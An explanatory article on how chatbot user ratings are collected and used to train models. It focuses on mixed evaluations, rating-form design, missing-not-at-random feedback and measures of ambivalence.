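# Using user ratings of AI responses as training signals when one user's evaluation is mixed

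## What a user rating records, and what a mixed evaluation is

User ratings of AI responses are the thumbs, stars and emoji reactions that people give to the output of chatbots and other generative AI products. Companies collect them to see how a product is doing. Some, including Meta and OpenAI, also train on them. They treat the ratings as evidence of what people want and adjust the model to produce more of what people rated well. User ratings cost little compared with hiring annotators, and they come from people who were using the product for a real task.

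A rating is a single value, but a person's opinion of a response often has more than one side. Someone can find an answer helpful but wrong in one place, or approve of it at first and later regret following it. A *mixed evaluation* is one user's judgement of one response that contains both approval and disapproval. The harm from reducing it to a single value depends on how developers use the rating.

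### From the click to the model

The usual method descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the standard form. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a *reward model*, which predicts how a person would rate other responses, and then fine-tune the language model on those predictions. The language model being trained is called the *policy* because it is treated as a rule for choosing a response.

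A user rating is a verdict on one response from whoever was using the product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta used such ratings from its Meta AI chatbot, where a user can press and hold on a response and choose a heart. They treat the rating as a function of a context and a response that returns 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 if not, whether the user hated the response or simply moved on. They assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation history, the latest prompt, the response and its label. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so they oversampled those messages to make up 10% of the set. They then trained a reward model, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, to estimate the probability that a response will get a heart.

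Han and colleagues then used the reward model to train the policy, a larger Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote four candidate responses to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the update used the selected candidate, with a penalty to keep the policy from drifting too far from where it started. Training ran for on the order of 10,000 steps and also used two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI similarly used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in the 2025 update to GPT-4o that its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* examines.

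A single click has little effect on the reward model because it is one example among a million. From all the clicks together, the model learns a general estimate of which responses people like, and the developer applies that estimate to responses no user has rated. Any misreading of the clicks therefore affects those responses too. If many people give hearts to cheerful answers that contain a mistake, the reward model has no label for the mistake and can learn only that answers of this sort get hearts.

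### One response or the whole conversation

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons usually appear under a single response. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 of 40 popular products with generative AI features asked for feedback. Many accepted feedback on a particular piece of text, but few accepted it on an image or the entire chat. HighLevel's help page for its assistant, *How to Provide Feedback on Ask AI Responses*, states that a thumbs rating covers the full answer, including any table or diagram.

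Users do not reliably agree on what a thumbs rating applies to. When Frik and colleagues tested a prototype on 13 eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether the thumbs concerned the content on the screen or the feature as a whole. The sample was small, but the confusion arose even where the feature had produced a single item. Interpretations varied even more when responses combined text with recommended listings.

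Companies also keep more than the rated response. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation around a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* provides for storing the entire conversation for up to five years. Training can still optimise only the final response and hold the earlier conversation fixed, as in a set-up described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a series of social chat models.

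A reaction is not always about the message it is attached to. Han and colleagues noticed that people often used the heart to end a conversation warmly. A heart on a parting "good luck" may be thanks for advice given six messages earlier, but the label is recorded for the goodbye.

### One answer, two verdicts

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a household budget spreadsheet. The answer is clear and encouraging, but one formula wrongly leaves December out of the yearly total. The user tries the formula and spots the error before rating the answer. On separate scales from 0 to 5, the user would give the answer a 4 for approval and a 4 for disapproval.

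Scales like these are called *separate* or *unipolar* because each runs from none to a lot of one thing. *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* describes a method in which people rate how positive something is, ignoring its negative side, and then how negative it is, ignoring its positive side. Researchers combine the two ratings into an index of ambivalence. Thumbs and stars are *bipolar* scales, which run from bad to good, so they can't record a 4 for positive and a 4 for negative at the same time.

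The conflict can be between aspects, which are qualities a person can judge separately, such as correctness, length or tone. Here the user likes the tone and clarity but dislikes the incorrectness. Souders and Yu (2025), in *Beyond the bipolar*, give a parallel from food delivery in which an outstanding meal arrives 45 minutes late. The customer rates satisfaction with the food at 9 out of 10 and dissatisfaction with the timing at 8 out of 10. A single bipolar rating would fall near the middle. They expect the satisfaction score to better predict whether the customer orders again, and the dissatisfaction score to better predict complaints and refund requests. This is an illustration rather than a finding, but it shows why someone would want both scores.

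A user's evaluation can also differ between parts of the response. The user likes the paragraph on how to lay out the categories but is annoyed by the line with the formula. In this example, the aspect and the part the user disliked both identify the same fault, but often they don't correspond so closely. An answer can be long-winded throughout, so that no single part is the problem, or two paragraphs can both be accurate and polite while only one is relevant to the question. A developer who learns only that the user disliked the correctness, or only which line they disliked, still has to work out the other half of the problem.

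Finally, the user may change their mind. Suppose they had clicked before trying the formula, when their approval was 4 and their disapproval was 0. Some weeks later the budget turns out to be short by a month's spending, and their disapproval is 4. The reverse can also happen, as when blunt criticism of a draft stings at first but later proves right. Such a user may never feel *ambivalence*, which psychologists define as holding positive and negative evaluations of the same thing at the same time. A second scale at the moment of the click would therefore not record the change, and someone would have to ask the user again later. When Cooper and Zafiroglu studied ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, the interface did not let users change a rating after submitting it.

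### The evaluative space model

The idea that approval and disapproval can vary separately owes much to the *evaluative space model* of the psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson. Attitude researchers had traditionally used a single line from negative to positive, assuming that whatever raises liking lowers disliking. In *Relationship Between Attitudes and Evaluative Space*, Cacioppo and Berntson (1994) argued that this was insufficient and that researchers needed to ask when the two move in opposition, together or independently. Their model puts positivity and negativity on separate axes. Each can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives nine combinations instead of the three a single line allows. Someone low on both is indifferent, while someone high on both is ambivalent. Behaviour is more restricted, because a person can hardly approach a thing and withdraw from it at the same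 time. As Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999) explain in *The Affect System Has Parallel and Integrative Processing Components*, the two inputs therefore merge into one net tendency. Indifference and ambivalence then produce similarly middling responses, so nobody can work out the two original values from the response.

Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a response of this kind. Whether people feel both ways at once is disputed. In *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) tested the model against a rival in which happiness and sadness exclude each other. The spreadsheet case holds whichever theory of feeling is right, because a person can have good reasons both to praise an answer and to complain about it.

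### Other states that leave the same mark

*Indifference* is the easiest to confuse with a mixed evaluation. An indifferent user might score the spreadsheet answer 1 for approval and 1 for disapproval. The difference is zero, just as it is for a user with a mixed evaluation who scores it 4 and 4. Priester and Petty (1996) use the example of Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it, and whose "neutral" answer would leave out most of what there is to know. The two states also differ in observable ways. According to *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, people take longer to evaluate things they are highly ambivalent about, report negative feelings and show physiological arousal. Yet Souders and Yu cite respondents who picked the middle of a bipolar scale and reported that their feelings were mixed.

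*Uncertainty* is a lack of knowledge. The user cannot tell whether the formula is right, but could find out by checking it and might then approve wholeheartedly. The user with two 4s has already checked and has nothing left to find out.

*Careless clicking* covers accidental clicks and ratings that users give without reading the response. Bad-faith rating is a similar problem, and Han and colleagues warn that user feedback is "occasionally adversarial". In all these cases, a developer can learn little or nothing from the click about what the user thought of the response.

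*Disagreement between users* cannot explain a single rating, but it can produce the same totals as conflict within each person. If 100 users all feel as the spreadsheet user does and each clicks thumbs up half the time, they will produce about 50 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down. A group of 50 entirely satisfied users and 50 entirely dissatisfied ones would produce the same split. If nothing else in the data separates the satisfied users from the dissatisfied ones, a reward model will estimate the probability of a thumbs up at about one half in both cases, even though the users in the first case need a corrected formula and those in the second may need two different answers.

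A single three-star rating is ambiguous even if users convert their evaluations to stars exactly. Suppose approval and disapproval are each measured in whole points from 0 to 5, and stars = 3 + 2 × (approval − disapproval) / 5, rounded to the nearest star. Of the 36 possible pairs of values, 16 produce three stars: the six in which the values are equal, from 0 and 0 up to 5 and 5, and the ten in which they differ by one point. Real users are less consistent than this formula. Souders and Yu suggest that people with mixed feelings may skew their answer toward the stronger feeling, in which case some mixed evaluations are not recorded as middle ratings.

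A thumbs rating has no middle option. When the user's positive and negative scores are both 4, subtracting one from the other gives zero, and the user has to choose thumbs-up, choose thumbs-down or leave without rating. A thumbs-down on the spreadsheet answer could come from plain dislike or from any of the histories below. A three-star rating could also come from any of those histories.

| Behind the rating | How it becomes a thumbs-down | How it becomes three stars |
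|---|---|---|
| Conflict between aspects | Correctness counts for more than tone | Tone and correctness offset each other |
| Conflict between parts | The formula outweighs the layout advice | Useful lines and one bad line average out |
| Conflict over time | The user rates only after December goes missing | The user remembers liking the answer and now knows its cost |
| Indifference | Some trifle tips the choice | Nothing in the answer mattered much |
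| Uncertainty | The formula looks suspect and the user has not checked it | The user stays in the middle for want of a check |
| Careless clicking | The finger slips | The middle star was nearest |

OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is probably right, and it is true of the spreadsheet user, who got a wrong formula. But this interpretation leaves out the user's 4 for approval. Training a policy on the thumbs-down alone discourages the clear explanation as much as the wrong formula.

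## Collecting ratings: what the form asks and who answers

The form determines how much of a mixed evaluation a user can record. Developers decide whether to offer thumbs or stars, whether a rating covers a response or a whole conversation, and whether to show a list of reasons or a comment box after the user rates.

Research on how users understand such forms is scarce. Frik and colleagues, from eBay and the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, inspected the 40 products and classified the feedback forms they found along 16 dimensions. Then 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and legal specialists, each judged three products against 11 usability criteria. Finally, 13 eBay users aged 36 to 70 tried a clickable prototype during one-hour video interviews. The researchers asked each user to imagine a problem, such as an inaccurate or offensive response, and to show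 how they would tell eBay about it. If there was time, they also asked about an experience with no problems.

None of these scenarios combined the two, so the study is better evidence of how people read a form than of how they fill one in when their evaluation is mixed. All 13 users came from one company's customer panel. eBay funded the work, employed two of the four authors and reviewed the manuscript, although the outside researchers ran the user interviews.

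### Thumbs or stars

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the simplest form to build and store. GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback*, a plan for the company's Duo assistant, adds only two fields to the existing record of a chat. One stores the feedback type, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the other stores the time of the click, so neither can show that a user had reservations about the response.

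A five-star scale would let the spreadsheet user choose a middle rating, but that rating would still record only the balance between approval and disapproval. Users in the eBay study mostly preferred thumbs. Some found it unclear what the stars were supposed to measure, and one complained of "too many shades of gray". The eBay staff thought that five levels might be too precise for the question. Frik and colleagues recommend thumbs, mainly because they take less effort.

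That is a reasonable basis for choosing a button people will use, but ease of use doesn't make thumbs a better measure of what people think. The users who disliked the extra rating levels were imagining a response with a definite problem, and a thumbs-down is adequate for that. Someone who liked half of a response might find the middle star more useful. But indifferent users pick the middle star too, so replacing stars with thumbs loses less information about mixed evaluations than it seems to.

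Thumbs up and thumbs down could act as two separate scales if the user could click both. Some participants thought the prototype might allow this. Several others objected that clicking both would send mixed signals and would not help eBay, or worried that the second click might cancel the first. The researchers recommend accepting one submission per output and then disabling the thumbs. This removes the confusion, but it also prevents a user from reporting a mixed evaluation with two clicks. Leaving both thumbs active would not be enough, because a developer who saw an up followed by a down could not tell whether the user held both opinions or had changed their mind.

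Comparisons have a similar limit. In 2023, ChatGPT's interface asked users who regenerated a response whether the new one was better, worse or the same. If the new spreadsheet answer included December but explained the layout badly, the user would again have to weigh one quality against the other. "The same" could mean that the two answers hardly differed or that each was much better in a different way.

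### A response, a part of it or the conversation

A user who rates each response separately can give different verdicts at different points in a conversation. Suppose the user complains about the missing December and the chatbot replies with a corrected formula. The user can give the first answer a thumbs-down and the second a thumbs-up, whereas a single rating for the conversation would have to combine the user's annoyance and relief. Rating each response still doesn't separate the good advice from the bad formula in the first answer, because both are in the same message.

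To capture a mixed evaluation, the developer has to let users rate the parts of a response separately. Frik and colleagues suggest that features with several kinds of output, such as text with recommended listings, could have a labelled pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for each part. They add that they have not fully tested this and that users will probably still put some feedback in the wrong place. The eBay staff had expected separate buttons to confuse users and to require more effort from anyone commenting on several parts.

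A more detailed method is to let people mark the text itself. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters mark spans of a response and give reasons. The reasons for liking a span include that it directly answers the question, states a useful fact, flags an important caveat or is well organised. If a form accepts both liked and disliked spans, the spreadsheet user can mark the layout advice as useful and the formula as wrong, and the form records both judgments and where each applies. Finding and highlighting passages takes more effort than pressing one button, and someone who came for help with a budget may be less patient with it than a paid rater. Marking spans also works less well when an answer is tiresome because it is too long, since there is no particular sentence to mark.

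### Reason buttons and free text

After a user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, many products show a short list of reasons to choose from. Frik and colleagues found that these lists always covered output quality, with options such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only sometimes covered harm or bias. Some forms allowed only one choice. Their own prototype let users pick several, but most participants were unsure whether they could or wrongly assumed they couldn't. More people understood when the researchers replaced the rounded buttons with checkboxes, although several remained unsure. The researchers recommend a label that tells users to choose all that apply.

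If a spreadsheet answer is both wrong and too long, and the user believes the form allows only one reason, they will probably choose the error. A developer counting the reasons will then underestimate how often length annoys people, because users tend to treat it as the lesser fault.

Letting users pick several reasons isn't enough for them to report a mixed evaluation, because in the usual design the thumb comes first and determines which list of reasons appears. The guidelines in the eBay study recommend listing accuracy, relevance, bias and technical failures after a thumbs-down, and ease of use, quality and time savings after a thumbs-up. Someone who presses thumbs-down can therefore choose three complaints but no compliment. The products the team inspected also asked for positive feedback less often, or in less detail, than negative feedback. If the spreadsheet user had pressed thumbs-up,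 many of these products would have recorded the approval without asking what was wrong.

A developer could show both lists after either thumb. The user could then select "inaccurate" and "clear explanation" together, and the choice of thumb would matter less. But two full lists would contain twice the recommended six to eight options, and participants thought eight was about right. Shorter lists would fit that range but would leave out more reasons.

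Free text has no such restriction. The spreadsheet user could write, "Clear layout, but the yearly total leaves out December." This comment shows what the user liked, what they disliked and where the fault is. Such detail can also help to repair a response. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), the share of cases in which models incorporated outside feedback and fixed the problem was 9 to 35 percentage points higher than the share they fixed without it.

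Far fewer people write comments than click a thumbs rating. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had submitted a thumbs rating and 29% had submitted open text. About 26% of the people who wrote comments said they did so at least half of the times they used ChatGPT, while 53% of the people who gave thumbs ratings said they gave them that often.

The label and size of a text box also affect what people write in it. The eBay prototype labeled its box "Do you have any other feedback?", and some participants thought the box was only for matters missing from the list of reasons. A user who had already selected "inaccurate" might then not say which formula was wrong. Others thought a small box called for a short answer. Even with unlimited space, users may not volunteer both sides of a mixed evaluation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found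 more than one category of feedback in only 5 of 443 annotated user messages.

The eBay prototype also had a link for withdrawing feedback, which stayed on the screen for six seconds. Participants thought it might be useful when they had sent feedback in the heat of the moment, but it would not help the user who discovers weeks later that the budget is short.

### How often people rate

Even a detailed rating form is useful only if users fill it in. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports how often users rated responses from Cider Chat, a coding assistant at Google. Over nine weeks, 372 users had about 6,300 conversations containing 36,000 turns. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). Conversations averaged 5.7 turns, and those with any ratings averaged fewer than two ratings. With ratings this sparse, a developer could seldom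 follow a user's opinion through a conversation.

Hearts on Meta AI messages were even rarer, at about 0.1%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A heart can only be positive, and Frik and colleagues found that feedback buttons are harder to find when people have to press and hold, as on Meta AI.

In the survey of ChatGPT users, by contrast, more than half of those who had used the thumbs said they did so at least half the time. But Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who had submitted feedback, screened part of their sample for it, and relied on respondents' memories. They state that the sample does not represent ChatGPT users in general, so the proportions don't show how often users rate responses. The survey is more informative about differences between people. Daily users were more likely to have used the thumbs, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were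 more likely to have written comments.

It also asked 78 people who had given no feedback for their reasons. Of these, 27 did not know they could give feedback, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. One was dissatisfied but thought feedback would not lead to improvements. None of the listed reasons mentioned mixed feelings, so a person who couldn't decide between thumbs up and thumbs down would have had to choose "other" or a less accurate reason.

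Some people may not rate a response because of who could see the rating. According to Microsoft's support page for Copilot, an IT administrator at a user's workplace or school can view the user's feedback, along with their name and samples of the content. An employee who had asked for help with an embarrassing mistake might well prefer not to give a rating. The ratings that are collected don't show how many people held back for this reason.

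### Ratings that are missing not at random

Low rating rates become a problem when a user's opinion of a response affects whether they rate it. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*. If the 0.6% of turns with a rating were a random sample, a large product would still have enough ratings to estimate what its users think.

Suppose people rate responses about recipes more often than responses about computer code, but within each topic satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often. The developer can see the topic of every conversation, rated or not, and can correct for the difference by giving ratings on code more weight. If dissatisfied users rate more often than satisfied ones, this correction fails because the developer doesn't know which of the users who left no rating were dissatisfied.

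Mixed evaluations can be underrepresented in ratings. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 responses, and users like 6,000, have mixed views about 2,500 and dislike 1,500. They rate 1% of the responses they like, 0.4% of those they have mixed views about and 3% of those they dislike.

| User's evaluation | Responses | Share of responses | Rating rate | Ratings | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
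| Liked | 6,000 | 60% | 1% | 60 | 52% |
| Mixed | 2,500 | 25% | 0.4% | 10 | 9% |
| Disliked | 1,500 | 15% | 3% | 45 | 39% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | 1.15% | 115 | 100% |

Mixed evaluations make up a quarter of the responses but only 10 of the 115 ratings. Disliked responses are 15% of the responses and 39% of the ratings. Collecting more ratings from the same users in the same way would not change these shares. With 10 million responses, the developer would have 115,000 ratings, including 10,000 from users with mixed evaluations.

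The form then hides the few mixed evaluations that do arrive. If five of the ten users press thumbs-up and five press thumbs-down, the developer sees 65 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down, which is 57% positive. If all ten press thumbs-up, the figure is 61%, and if all ten press thumbs-down, it is 52%. All three figures are fairly close to the 60% of responses that users liked. That closeness comes from the particular numbers in this example, but the developer might take it as evidence that the ratings were accurate. None of the figures shows that a quarter of the responses had both good and bad points.

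The result depends on the assumed rate of 0.4%. If users rated 1.4% of the responses they had mixed views about, these would supply 35 of 140 ratings, the same proportion as their share of the responses. Above 1.4%, mixed evaluations would be overrepresented.

### Do people with mixed views rate less?

Research on reviews of hotels, restaurants and products gives the best reason to expect a low rate. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) distinguishes two biases in such reviews. People who expect to like a product are more likely to buy it, which pushes ratings up. People with moderate experiences are less likely to write about them, which leaves fewer middling ratings. Together these biases produce the familiar J-shaped distribution, with many high ratings, some very low ones and few in between. The second bias could apply directly to chatbot responses, but the first matters less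 because users cannot inspect a response before asking for it.

*Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings* (2025) describes how two hotels with the same average rating could differ because guests with neutral opinions did not review one of them. It also notes that the size of this bias is hard to estimate without data from the people who did not rate.

But a moderate experience can be either mixed or ordinary throughout. A guest who loved the room but couldn't sleep for the noise has much more to write about than one who found the hotel ordinary in every respect, and might be keener to leave a review, perhaps even keener than a mildly satisfied guest. The evidence about missing three-star reviews does not show which kind of guest didn't leave one.

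*Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (2025) offers a possible counterexample. It examines researchers who post their conference review scores on the forums Zhihu and Reddit, and finds that the posted scores are higher than those of all submissions. Three groups contribute to this bias, including the "borderliners", who, judging by their name, have scores near the line for acceptance. They post despite their middling scores, probably because they have something to gain from discussing them, whereas rating an AI response rarely brings the user any immediate benefit.

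Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give people with mixed evaluations another reason to leave without rating. The spreadsheet user, for example, has to decide which half of their opinion to leave out. If this puts people off, the gap in rating rates between users with mixed evaluations and those who are clearly satisfied or dissatisfied should be smaller on forms with stars, and smaller still on forms that accept praise and criticism separately. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI responses. A test would need to ask a random sample of users for both sides of their evaluation, then compare the answers of those who had rated unprompted with the answers of those who hadn't.

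*Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) notes that people may report only the aspects that made the strongest impression on them. A user could therefore fill in a detailed form but leave out the praise they felt less strongly about, and the developer would receive what looked like a simple complaint.

### Correcting for who answers

Statisticians have methods for correcting samples in which some people are more likely to answer than others. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), a paper from Cisco, adapts these methods to chatbot ratings to estimate the proportion of all interactions, rated or not, that were satisfactory.

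Their method sorts interactions into topics by the meaning of the text and estimates the proportion of satisfactory interactions in each topic, q꜀. It then averages these proportions, weighting each by the topic's share of all interactions, π꜀, instead of its share of the ratings. The estimate is therefore Q = Σ π꜀q꜀. This weighting prevents coding answers, for example, from dominating the result if people rate them unusually often.

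Averaging by topic does not help if dissatisfied users rate more often within a topic. Suppose a topic has 1,000 interactions, with 30 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. These counts could come from 500 satisfied and 500 dissatisfied users, with 6% of each group rating, or from 750 satisfied users rating at 4% and 250 dissatisfied users rating at 12%. The developer cannot tell which from the ratings, because two counts are not enough to determine three unknowns (the proportion satisfied and the two rating rates).

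To choose between such possibilities, the paper adds *priors*, which are statements of what an analyst expects before looking at the data. It assumes that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, with considerable room for variation around both numbers. It makes no comparable assumption about how good the responses are.

They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 10. They treated scores of 7 or more as satisfactory and the rest as unsatisfactory. From 20,000 responses they kept 10,232 in 18 topics and dropped the other 49%, which did not fit clearly into any topic. Of these 10,232, 62.5% were satisfactory. They then simulated the ratings. Each topic had its own basic rating rate, and dissatisfied users were more likely to rate by a factor drawn separately for each topic,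 which could be as high as 10 in the main test. The plain average of the ratings put satisfactory responses at 26%, an error of 36 percentage points. The corrected estimate was 55%, an error of about 8 points.

Repeating the test with other limits on the factor gave these errors:

| Upper limit on how much likelier dissatisfied users are to rate | Error of the plain average, in points | Error after correction, in points |
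|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract reports errors of 4 to 13 points for the corrected estimate and 25 to 43 points for the plain average. The 25 seems to be a slip, since the paper's results give 2.5. In that case, the correction made the estimate worse because satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, but the method still adjusted for a difference between them.

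It also succeeded in the other tests partly because its assumptions matched the simulation. Morandi and Viswanathan drew each topic's basic rating rate uniformly from between 2% and 12%, so the average was 7%, the same as the centre of their prior. A developer with a real product would not have such an accurate prior. Morandi and Viswanathan's other statistical models, which lacked these priors, missed the true figure by 22 to 33 points in the main test. The corrected estimates were also imprecise. In 50 further simulations, the 95% interval always included the true figure but was typically about 40 points wide.

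The authors say that developers can get suitable priors from the ratings they already have. Their shortcut assumes that half of all interactions are satisfactory, which makes the ratio between the two rating rates equal to the number of thumbs down divided by the number of thumbs up. But if a developer puts this ratio back into the formula, the overall estimate is 50% however people rated. The authors argue that the procedure isn't circular because their priors are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess about quality. Wide priors do let the estimate move away from 50%, but they also leave the developer less certain of the correct value.

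The direction of the bias is uncertain too. Morandi and Viswanathan mention a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive while the true figure was 83%, but the 83% is itself an estimate, from an earlier disclosure of the same method that Morandi co-wrote. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) reached the opposite conclusion about a customer chat service. A model trained on the rated conversations predicted that most customers who did not rate had been dissatisfied. This is a prediction about a different kind of service, but it casts doubt on any general rule that angry users are more likely to leave a thumbs rating.

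Estimates of user satisfaction based on ratings depend heavily on whether satisfied or dissatisfied users rate more often. In samples described in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), 75.7% of ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude were thumbs up in October 2024, and 73.4% were in November. If dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the October figure would imply that about 89% of responses were satisfactory. If they were half as likely, it would imply about 61%. *Who's in Charge?* warns that people who rate are a self-selected group and that their conversations may differ from typical use.

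None of these calculations allows for a mixed evaluation. In the Cisco model every interaction is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and in the simulation every thumb matches the true state. To see the effect in the example of 10,000 responses, suppose the developer somehow knows that users rate 1% of the responses they like and 3% of those they dislike, and that the ten users with mixed evaluations split evenly between the thumbs. Each thumbs-up then stands for 100 responses and each thumbs-down for about 33. The 65 thumbs up represent 6,500 liked responses and the 50 thumbs down represent 1,667 disliked ones, so the corrected approval rate is about 80%.

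Users actually liked 60% of the responses without reservation. Counting half of the mixed cases as approval would raise the figure to 72.5%, still below the corrected estimate. The two estimated groups also add up to only 8,167 responses. The missing 1,833 belong to users with mixed evaluations, who rated less often than the developer assumed. A developer who knew both rates exactly could notice the shortfall, but one who estimated them from the same ratings could adjust them until it disappeared.

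Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the estimate against a small set of interactions whose quality people have judged separately. If the developer drew 200 of the 10,000 responses at random, users would have mixed views about about 50 of them, five times as many as among all 115 volunteered ratings. To identify these responses, the developer would have to ask the users themselves, with separate questions about what was good and what was bad.

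## Detecting mixed evaluations with separate scales and repeated questions

To collect separate ratings of the spreadsheet answer, a developer could ask, "Ignoring anything you disliked, how good was this answer?" and then, "Ignoring anything you liked, how bad was it?" Users would answer each question on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("very"). Psychologists who study ambivalence use similar wording. Extra questions take effort to answer, so it is better to ask a small random sample of users than to ask everyone.

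### From two ratings to one number

Call the positive rating P and the negative rating N. The usual way to combine them is a formula that Thompson, Zanna and Griffin published in 1995:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first part of the formula is the average of the two ratings, which is high when the person has strong views. The formula then subtracts the gap between the ratings, because someone whose ratings are far apart leans clearly to one side. The last column of the table shows P − N, which is roughly what a bipolar scale records.

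| P | N | Average | Gap | Ambivalence | P − N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

P − N is zero both for the spreadsheet user, who gave two 4s, and for a person with no opinion, who gave two 0s. But the formula gives the spreadsheet user a 4 and the person with no opinion a 0. Wholehearted approval and wholehearted disapproval both score −2.5.

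A score of zero is harder to interpret because it doesn't always mean indifference. The formula also gives zero whenever one rating is three times the other, as in the last row, where the person mostly liked the answer but had a small complaint. The numbering of the scales also affects the score. If both start at 1 instead of 0, a person with no opinion scores 1.

A developer who stores only the result of the formula also loses the direction of the evaluation, because P = 4 and N = 3 give the same score as P = 3 and N = 4. It is safer to keep P and N and use the formula to sort them.

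### Asking whether the user feels torn

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they feel conflicted. These questions measure *felt* or *subjective* ambivalence, whereas the formula calculates *objective* ambivalence. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* used three such questions, about conflicting thoughts and feelings, indecision, and mixed feelings.

The two measures often disagree. Weng and DeMarree (2019), in *An Examination of Whether Mindfulness Can Predict the Relationship*, report that they usually correlate at about 0.4 to 0.5, so each accounts for only 16% to 25% of the variation in the other. They suspected that people who accept their own thoughts without judging them would feel less torn by the same mixture of views, but the combined effect across five studies was close to zero.

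The measures could easily disagree for the spreadsheet user, who knows what is good about the answer and what is wrong with it, and may simply fix the formula and keep the layout. Asked about inner conflict, this user might truthfully report none. A developer who wants to find mixed evaluations should therefore rely on the separate ratings. The question about conflict is more useful for predicting discomfort or delay, since people who feel torn tend to put off decisions.

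The *evaluative space grid* collects both ratings with one click. Schneider, van Harreveld and colleagues (2015), in *The path of ambivalence*, gave participants a five-by-five grid, with levels of positive feeling along one side and levels of negative feeling along the other. The spreadsheet user would click near the corner where both are high, and an indifferent user would click near the opposite corner. The grid takes no more clicks than a star rating, but users need an explanation of how it works.

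### What a middling rating hides

The robot study compared the two kinds of scale. The researchers asked 45 people, nearly all students, to evaluate "robots" and "staplers". They chose these words because 39 people in a pilot had rated them almost identically, near the middle of a bipolar scale. In the main study, robots averaged 5.89 and staplers 5.80 on a nine-point scale from negative to positive.

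Answers to the other questions differed between robots and staplers. The ambivalence formula gave an average of 4.31 for robots and 2.34 for staplers. On the questions about felt conflict, which also ran from 1 to 9, robots averaged 5.70 and staplers 2.99. Participants also found robots far more exciting. Someone who saw only the bipolar ratings would have concluded that people viewed robots and staplers in much the same way.

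This shows that a bipolar scale can hide a large difference. It does not show how often a middling rating conceals a mixed evaluation, because the researchers picked one object they expected to give people mixed feelings and one they expected to leave people indifferent. Chatbot responses would fall at many points between the two.

*Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* reports ratings of 796 pictures by 3,232 participants, mostly from a representative American sample and a German university. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100, and each picture received at least 20 ratings on every scale. To test the scales, the researchers compared pictures from four food groups. They expected fruit to be plainly positive, carbohydrates such as bread and oats to be neutral, and sweets and meat to be ambivalent.

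| Food | Bipolar rating | Positive | Negative | Felt conflict | Ambivalence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 71 | 78 | 26 | 19 | −12 |
| Carbohydrates | 66 | 73 | 31 | 25 | 0 |
| Sweets | 66 | 74 | 40 | 34 | 10 |
| Meat | 39 | 49 | 60 | 43 | 6 |

Sweets and carbohydrates had the same bipolar rating and almost the same positive rating, but negative ratings and felt conflict were both about nine points higher for sweets. The bipolar rating was favourable rather than at the midpoint, so it hid people's reservations about sweets, just as a thumbs-up can hide a user's complaint about a formula. A developer who looks for mixed evaluations only among three-star ratings will miss these cases.

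People rated the carbohydrates 73 for positive and 31 for negative, which means they liked this food with a few reservations. But the formula gave an average of almost exactly 0, so the researchers treated the carbohydrates as neutral.

The ratings of meat show why the order of calculation matters. Putting the average ratings of 49 and 60 into the formula would give a score of about 43, but the reported score is 6. The researchers must have applied the formula to each person's ratings and then averaged the results. The reported figures imply that the average gap between one person's two ratings was about 48 points, so many people were strongly for or strongly against a given picture of meat. The averages look mixed because these opposing opinions cancelled out. The sample included 461 vegetarians and vegans, who may account for part of this. A developer who averaged P and N across users before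 applying the formula would mistake disagreement between users for conflict within each of them.

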